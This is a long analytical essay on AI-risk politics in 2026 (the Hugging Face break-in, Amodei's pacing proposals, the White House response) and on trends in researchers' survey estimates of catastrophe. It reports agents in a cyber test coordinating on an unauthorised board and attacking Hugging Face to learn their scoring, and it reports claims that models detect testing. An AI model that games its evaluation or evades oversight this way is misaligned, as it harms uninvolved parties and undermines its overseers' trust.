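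Officials were mainly worried about hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the tasks Trump gave federal agencies, two of which were to prioritize the security of military and national security networks within 30 days. On 11 June, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the administration's AI policy had reached a "hinge point", and that Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had underscored both the risks and the opportunities in areas like cyber.

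In the same month, less than a year and a half after revoking Biden's order, Trump's government used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes this to a fear that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and adds that officials used export law because America had no safety law written for AI.

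The companies were growing more worried too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared legislators to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello. He wrote that four years earlier, AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and now they did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Anthropic called for an option to pause development, though not for a pause. Before September, about 1,337 employees of AI companies had signed a joint statement, several times the number of people inside and outside the industry who signed the one-sentence statement when it appeared in 2023. The joint statement doesn't show what employees who didn't sign it thought.

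### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

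In 1960 Wiener worried about a machine that wins a war game on points while its country is destroyed. The agents at Hugging Face made a small-scale version of that mistake when they attacked a company unrelated to their task to get information about their score. They did not need a will of their own or any hostility to people to do this, roughly as Russell had argued with his coffee robot. The coffee robot was a thought experiment, but after the attack critics could no longer object that nobody had seen a real system behave this way.

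Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Axios was covering it by 20 July. In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of concerns about cybersecurity. Most politicians paid little attention to the break-in until September, when Senator Josh Hawley, who had helped lead the Senate's AI hearings in 2023, took it up.

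### A resignation with 115 million views

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. By the following evening, the post had more than 115 million views (Mills, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

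Coxon was not a senior figure. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) has "3 years of working at the lab" in its headline, but he told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months, after a spell at OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would later, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pressing ahead.

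Coxon's post mattered because it was a claim about what insiders privately believe, which is hard to observe from outside. Two facts made it more credible. First, he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his, so he gained nothing from making the company sound powerful, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. Second, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger kept his job, so he had more to lose by agreeing than Coxon did. Still, the views of two researchers don't show what the industry as a whole believes.

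Coxon told Mills that current models "know when they're being tested". If he is right, a good safety test result is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a model may behave differently once the test is over.

### What Amodei proposed

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. I. J. Good had deduced in 1965 that this would happen, and Amodei reported that it had begun at Anthropic and other companies.

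His second reason was the incident at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast depends on agents becoming much more capable, their aims staying as unreliable as they were in July, and defenders failing to catch up. Amodei had some evidence for the assumption about aims, since milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Unlike most warnings about AI, the forecast has a date, so people will be able to check it between March and September 2027.

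He proposed a plan in three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need their governments' support, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.
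3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other was complying.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. He took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The other two steps depend on this one, because no company can safely slow down unless it knows that its rivals are slowing down too.

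He also argued that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time could not deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world. Studying their failures would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models did misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about technical research but a weaker reply to the 2023 letter, because governments could have used a pause to write rules and set up inspections, whatever the models could do.

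For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on systems that improve themselves. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast," and compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

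### How much China limits a slowdown

Amodei set a limit on how far the democracies should slow down by themselves. As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, they can slow only by the size of American companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed further, the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

The size of the lead is therefore decisive. If America were eight months ahead, its companies could spend eight months on safety before China caught up, which is less than the year or two that Amodei wanted. To get the rest, America would have to slow China down or persuade it to slow down too. On the same day, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and for a national testing law that could block unsafe models. The chip ban would lengthen the lead but might make China less willing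 to sign the agreements in the third step.

Bauschard agreed that America could not simply stop while China continued, but found two weaknesses in Amodei's argument. First, Amodei did not say what a country has to lead in, and a better model does not by itself produce drones, which require factories, minerals and trained crews. Second, Bauschard saw a contradiction between Amodei's warning that advanced AI might escape human control and his assumption, when discussing China, that the same systems would remain weapons under the state's control. The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei also expected Chinese projects to risk losing control. But if that risk is high, the main effect of winning the race would be to face it first.

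### Who agreed and who didn't

Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk, who rents a great deal of data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI too. Garekar reported that within three days Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had expressed support and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had indicated agreement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that committed them to nothing, but this time Altman and Amodei had made a promise that outsiders could check.

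Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Days earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had called for mandatory national safety requirements and international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop. So OpenAI had moved in this direction before Amodei's essay came out.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected that the proposed slowdown was an attempt to hold back newer competitors. He also wrote on 13 September that if a company's unreleased models frightened it, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

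Sacks was right about part of the plan. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to admit evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law before working on safety. Sacks's objection is weaker on pace, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals and barely delay the most dangerous systems. The political scientist Dave Karpf accepted that a race between unregulated companies was dangerous, but he drew a different conclusion from Sacks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself.

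President Trump rejected the idea on 13 September, during a visit to Ireland. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. He conceded that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he phoned Huang, who was speaking at a conference, and told the audience that the fear was "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world.

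Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but it fits badly with Sacks's argument, because rules that would ruin the leading companies cannot also be a scheme to protect them from competition.

Voters were pressuring members of Congress, with midterm elections less than seven weeks away. Garekar found proposals, including one to ban superintelligent AI and others on biological and nuclear dangers, but no firm plans and little will to regulate.

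### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their reports, websites and other official communications. Existing laws kept the old words, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

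Researchers keep that word for AI far beyond human ability, but under the order an agency would use it even for a program that sorts its mail. The word will therefore appear far more often in federal documents after September 2026, and most of that increase won't reflect greater official concern.

Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's view that the order was an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing supports that reading. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the executives also signed an accord that day. The accord had more substance than the order. Amodei later wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump praised it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

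In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). JD Vance, who had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, also joined, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

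The force has 120 days to make recommendations, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes two camps among its members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models. By October the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under this system. The other camp, Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, was wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition.

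Scott Kupor, one of the co-chairs, told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete. He and other officials preferred outside audits and reports to company boards, because an executive who misled auditors or the board could be in serious trouble under securities law. That would give voluntary promises some legal force, but securities law protects investors, and a company can tell its investors the truth about a risk and still take it. Kupor also said that the government had to take Americans' anxieties seriously and show them that the technology "is good", so part of the force's job was evidently to reassure people.

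This seems to have been both belief and rebranding, from different people and about different dangers. Officials had already blocked two models and begun examining others before release, at some cost to American companies. They are unlikely to have done so if they thought every warning was a hoax. But they mostly feared hacking, and these actions are poor evidence that they expected to lose control of AI.

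### China, California and a quarrel over control

Before Bessent led an American delegation to talks with China in September, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged both governments to discuss loss of control and how to moderate the pace of AI development. The White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline is a modest measure, but it can help during an incident even if the two governments agree on nothing else.

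In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards.

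The essay in the party journal weakens the common American assumption that China will race whatever anyone else does, although it is not a policy and Chinese leaders may have wanted foreign readers to see it. If some Chinese officials share the fear, the agreements that Amodei ranked by difficulty are less far-fetched than they seemed in Paris.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. To win, California has to show only that OpenAI failed in its duties over something that had already happened, not that AI might end the world. Sacks had warned AI companies in September that they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. A ruling against OpenAI could give developers a reason to be careful regardless of who is President.

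Later that month the companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought people would hand over decisions, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He told Newsweek that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI governing society was different from one carrying out a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

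This dispute was about passive loss of control, which Weizenbaum had feared in 1976, rather than agents attacking a target that nobody had given them, as at Hugging Face. Outside evaluators cannot do much about passive loss of control, because it can happen even when every system is working as intended.

### Where officials stood in early December

Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had begun to do. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, and provide for pacing in general. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm.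 But he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

People who had worried about AI for longer thought this was too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows, so an international agreement was probably necessary. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and to resume only if negotiations failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability, but called Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and complained that Amodei asserted, without argument, that careful work would make AI safe.

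Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard it is to make a superintelligent system safe. If one or two years of good research would be enough, America could perhaps secure that time on its own by using its lead and limiting China's access to chips, but no plausible lead is long enough if the research would take ten. Neither of them can yet show which timescale is closer to the truth.

In early December the federal government was still relying on voluntary reviews, an unenforceable accord and a task force that had not finished its work. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The 120 days end around the start of February 2027, six weeks before the earliest date in Amodei's forecast about the internet.

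## Did researchers' own estimates move as much as the headlines?

In October 2023, between the one-sentence extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, the research project AI Impacts sent a survey to about 20,000 AI researchers, and 2,778 responded. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI turns out as badly as human extinction was 5 percent. The median was also 5 percent in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and in 2016, when most of the field still avoided the subject. Over those seven years, researchers mostly changed their minds about other things, such as how soon machines will match people.

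### The polls of 2012 to 2016

Forty years after Michie's poll, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of specialists, and 170 of 549 people replied (31 percent). They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave the worst outcome 18 percent.

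People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field that aims to build human-level AI, put the probability of the worst outcome at 24 percent. The most-cited AI authors put it at 8 percent, and members of a Greek professional association at 6 percent. Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had been to conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The general-intelligence group was also more likely to reply, with a response rate of 65 percent, compared with 29 percent for the most-cited authors and 10 percent for the Greek association. The 18 percent estimate therefore mainly reflected the opinions of people already drawn to the subject.

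Oren Etzioni surveyed a more mainstream sample in 2016. He asked 193 fellows of AAAI, the professional body behind the 2009 panel, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, and 80 (41 percent) replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. He published the result in MIT Technology Review, where the headline was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

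Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, but had drawn a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. Someone who expected superintelligence in 40 years, and feared it, would have chosen the most popular answer. Dafoe and Russell were right about this. Etzioni's poll is good evidence that senior researchers did not expect superintelligence soon, but he did not ask them what they thought would happen when it came.

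### What moved between 2016 and 2023

AI Impacts began its survey series in 2016 by contacting researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It kept Müller and Bostrom's five outcomes but defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, and 20 percent to an "extremely good" one.

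In 2019, a different team surveyed authors from the same two conferences and resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the respondents' forecasts, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports their views on safety research. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when it widened the pool from two publication venues to six. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results.

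| Year | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Even chance of machines matching people by | Want safety research to have more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 | 49% |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2% | 2060 | 68% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 | 70% |

The 2019 team worded some questions differently, so its 2 percent may not be a real dip. The other changes are easier to interpret. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare all three AI Impacts surveys. Support for more safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, but by only two more in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. The 2022 survey closed in early August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers' support therefore grew mainly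 before most officials and editors were paying attention to AI risk. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome also fell from 20 to 10 percent.

Their dates followed the opposite pattern. The year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then came 13 years closer in little more than a year. Bengio's change of mind in 2023 was also mainly about timing. The dates are shaky, though. When AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could do every *occupation*, the answer was 2116, about 70 years later than the date for every task, although a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation.

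On one measure, researchers became slightly less worried in the year that TIME ran a cover about the end of humanity. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 percent.

### How the same answers can give 5 percent and 16 percent

AI Impacts also asked about extinction directly, randomly assigning respondents differently worded questions to see how much the wording mattered. The broadest version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Among the 1,321 people who answered it in 2023, the median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so a journalist could truthfully have reported either.

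For example, if ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent, the median would be 5 percent, because the two middle answers are both 5. The answers add up to 163, so the mean would be 16.3 percent, which is higher than seven of the ten answers. The two highest answers account for 120 of the 163 points.

If the three most worried people halve their estimates, to 10, 25 and 35 percent, the mean drops to 9.3 percent and the median does not change. The fall in the mean between 2022 and 2023 could have happened in much the same way. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. The mean gives weight to a worried minority, which makes sense if some of them know something the others don't. But it also gives the most weight to the most extreme answers, which may be the least careful.

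Another version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. It had a higher median, 10 percent, and a mean of 19.4 percent. Taken literally, the higher median is inconsistent with the first version's, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. Some people may have found the danger easier to picture when given a specific cause, and others may have estimated the risk *if* control failed. The third version, limited to the next 100 years, had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent.

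The mean answer to the first version barely changed, from 15.7 percent in 2022 to 16.2 percent in 2023. But only 149 people answered it in 2022, and their answers varied widely, so the true average could have risen or fallen by three or four points without the change showing up in the two surveys.

### A probability and a greatest worry

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading the answers and sorting them by hand. Of 3,718 coded responses, 10.6 percent named malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse, 8.8 percent misinformation and 7.1 percent the effect on jobs. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0 percent, and existential risk for 3.4 percent. Karanam called the result "a clear corrective to the media hype surrounding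 existential risk".

The size of these groups depends on how the answers were sorted. Smaller categories held answers about advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety, and some of those answers reflect the same concern. Adding all of these categories to existential risk and to alignment and control gives at most 12 percent, which is more than any single category in the list but still a small minority.

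AI Impacts and the UCL team can both be right, because they asked different questions. A researcher might think that AI is 90 percent likely to fill elections with convincing fakes and 5 percent likely to end humanity. She would answer "5 percent" if asked for the probability of extinction but "misinformation" if asked what worries her most, and the second answer would leave out her estimate of extinction. AI Impacts found a similar order of worries when it asked about eleven scenarios in 2023. False information was a substantial or extreme concern for 86 percent of respondents, while a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern.

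In 2023, 68 percent of AI Impacts' respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors in which 72 percent were optimistic about where AI would end up. They also cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, in which 36 percent found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

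It is still odd for a person to believe in a 5 percent chance of extinction and worry more about fake videos. Most people would not board an aircraft with a 5 percent chance of crashing. Perhaps researchers, like other people, worry most about what is near and what they can affect. Or perhaps many of them do not believe their 5 percent estimate the way they believe an aircraft's safety record. The surveys do not show which explanation is right.

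### Why specialists disagree

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such gaps. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading conference, and 111 replied (10 percent).

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in one regard AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other regard advanced AI as an agent that will acquire drives to preserve itself and gain control. Russell and LeCun had argued in 2019 about whether AI would acquire such drives, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Yet 63 percent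 of Field's respondents had either never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for the idea that it would, or knew only the name.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such terms, and Field suggests that advocates should start by explaining the concepts. The correlation only weakly supports that advice, because knowing the arguments may make people worry, but people who worry also read the arguments. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which made the link stronger. The respondents also don't divide neatly into two camps, since 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

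Forecasters without a stake in AI gave much lower estimates, at least in 2022. In a tournament that year, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 88 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events months or a few years ahead, how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100. The superforecasters' median answer was 0.38 percent. The median was 3 percent among AI experts and 4.75 percent among specialists in existential risk, though only 15 of those specialists took part. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another, but months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

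The superforecasters know how often dramatic predictions fail and the AI experts know the technology, but nobody has a record of predicting events 80 years away. The tournament's estimates also differ from AI Impacts' 5 percent partly because the tournament asked only about extinction, while AI Impacts included permanent disempowerment.

By the early summer of 2026, superforecasters and experts gave similar estimates for smaller disasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median superforecaster gave 70 percent, slightly more than the median expert. Both groups gave it a 25 percent chance of happening by 2031. The experts' estimates also depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. Their median estimate that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2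 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Experts who agree on how dangerous a given system would be could therefore still differ fivefold in their estimates because they disagree about how soon it will be built.

The highest estimates come from people who work on reducing AI risk. In February 2026, before a private summit on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 percent, the mean 34 percent, and the range 5 to 95 percent. The question did not mention AI, so the figures also include risks from nuclear war and engineered diseases. More importantly, people who think the danger is large are more likely to make a career of reducing it, and the organisers invited people with such careers. The median is therefore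 a poor estimate of what AI researchers believe, though it fairly describes the views of leaders in AI safety.

### Dietterich's objection and AI Impacts' answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, respondents to some questions had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. If someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of that, and a 5 percent chance of disaster if it happens, their estimate of the total risk is 1 percent, but AI Impacts would have recorded 5 percent.

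This is a sound objection to the question about long-run impact, which produced the 5 percent in every year from 2016. It does not apply to the three questions about extinction, which contain no such assumption. Their medians were 5, 10 and 5 percent. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who regretted taking part, complained that those questions did not specify how extinction would happen. That is true of two of them, but the other named loss of control as the cause and had the highest median.

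Dietterich's refusal also shows how the results could be biased. If sceptics tend to look at the questions and leave, the surveys will exaggerate researchers' concern. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, which adds to the suspicion. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, often $50, so that people would take part whatever their views. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95 percent reached the end.

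These precautions are better than those in most surveys of researchers. The UCL team's survey, as AI Impacts points out, had a response rate of 4 percent. But 85 percent of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not take part, and their views are unknown. About 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, but they make up only about 9 percent of everyone invited. If everyone else invited thought the chance was zero, the median for the whole group would be zero. That is implausible, but ruling out the possibility that nonrespondents were simply less worried than respondents would require evidence about the people who did not reply.

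Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent. Not all the differences in response rates that AI Impacts could measure suggest that the survey exaggerated the risk. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who replied gave higher estimates.

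This is a strong answer to the charge of selection bias, but it supports another of Dietterich's complaints, that most respondents are not doing a careful risk analysis. If people who have barely considered the question give the same number as everyone else, careful thought can't have much influence on the number. Such estimates are also easy to shift. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that at the Harvard event in March 2026, nine of the fifteen people who had previously heard little about the subject raised their estimates within about an hour. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the paper and the book under discussion, and the audience had chosen to come, so the effect may not be the same size among researchers.

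The way people write down small probabilities may matter even more. Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that this explains her results, because a researcher who means one in a million would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. She adds that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. Her reply makes it unlikely that researchers mean one in a million. But "5 percent" may be a conventional way of writing "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out", in which case researchers could give the same answer for years while their beliefs changed.

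Finally, the respondents changed from one survey to the next. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who published in the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider pool did not distort the comparison with 2022. But half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so they had not started when AI Impacts ran its first survey. A constant median therefore shows that successive groups of researchers gave the same answer, but it does not show whether individual researchers kept the same view.

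### The gap after 2023

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but did not publish the results until after October 2025. The resulting paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers answered about two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more recent, but it finished on 10 June 2026, a month before the break-in.

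Since then, most of the evidence has again come from individuals speaking publicly. Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had worried about AI for many years, so the new part of his warning was how soon he thought this could happen.

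One survey from the autumn suggests that a wider group had moved. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 percent of AI Impacts' respondents had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 38 percent preferred faster progress. The increase is large and fits the events of the summer, but AI Impacts had not offered stopping as an answer. A researcher could also want to slow down because machines have begun to help build their successors, without having raised their estimate of the danger.

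Up to 2023, researchers' estimates of the risk moved far less than the headlines, while their expected dates moved about as sharply as the headlines. Nobody yet knows whether this is also true of 2026. To find out, AI Impacts would have to ask researchers its old questions again, preferably some of the people who answered in 2023, or the Forecasting Research Institute would have to ask the same panel its June questions again.

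## Did the press lead opinion on AI risk or follow it?

The longest measured record of how the press has covered AI comes from one newspaper. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied every article The New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million in all. Horvitz had co-chaired the 2009 panel on AI's long-term future.

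They extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in total, and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers judged whether the paragraph was about AI, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic on a five-point scale, and ticked any specific hopes or fears it mentioned, such as better healthcare or loss of control. If even one worker ticked a hope or fear in one paragraph, the whole article counted as mentioning it.

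Coverage of AI shrank in the AI winter of the late 1980s, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last few years. That share was very low to begin with, and the researchers found only 231 mentions in thirty years.

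The one-tick rule tends to overcount. When Fast and Horvitz checked the labels for military uses of AI, about a fifth were wrong. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but missed about two in five of the genuine cases. A mention of loss of control also doesn't necessarily express fear. One of their examples is the opening of the Times' 2009 story about Horvitz's panel, which had largely discounted the danger.

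Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where mentions of losing control of AI rose much as they had in the newspaper. The newspaper may have influenced the people posting, or its writers and the people posting may have been reacting to the same events.

### What changed after ChatGPT

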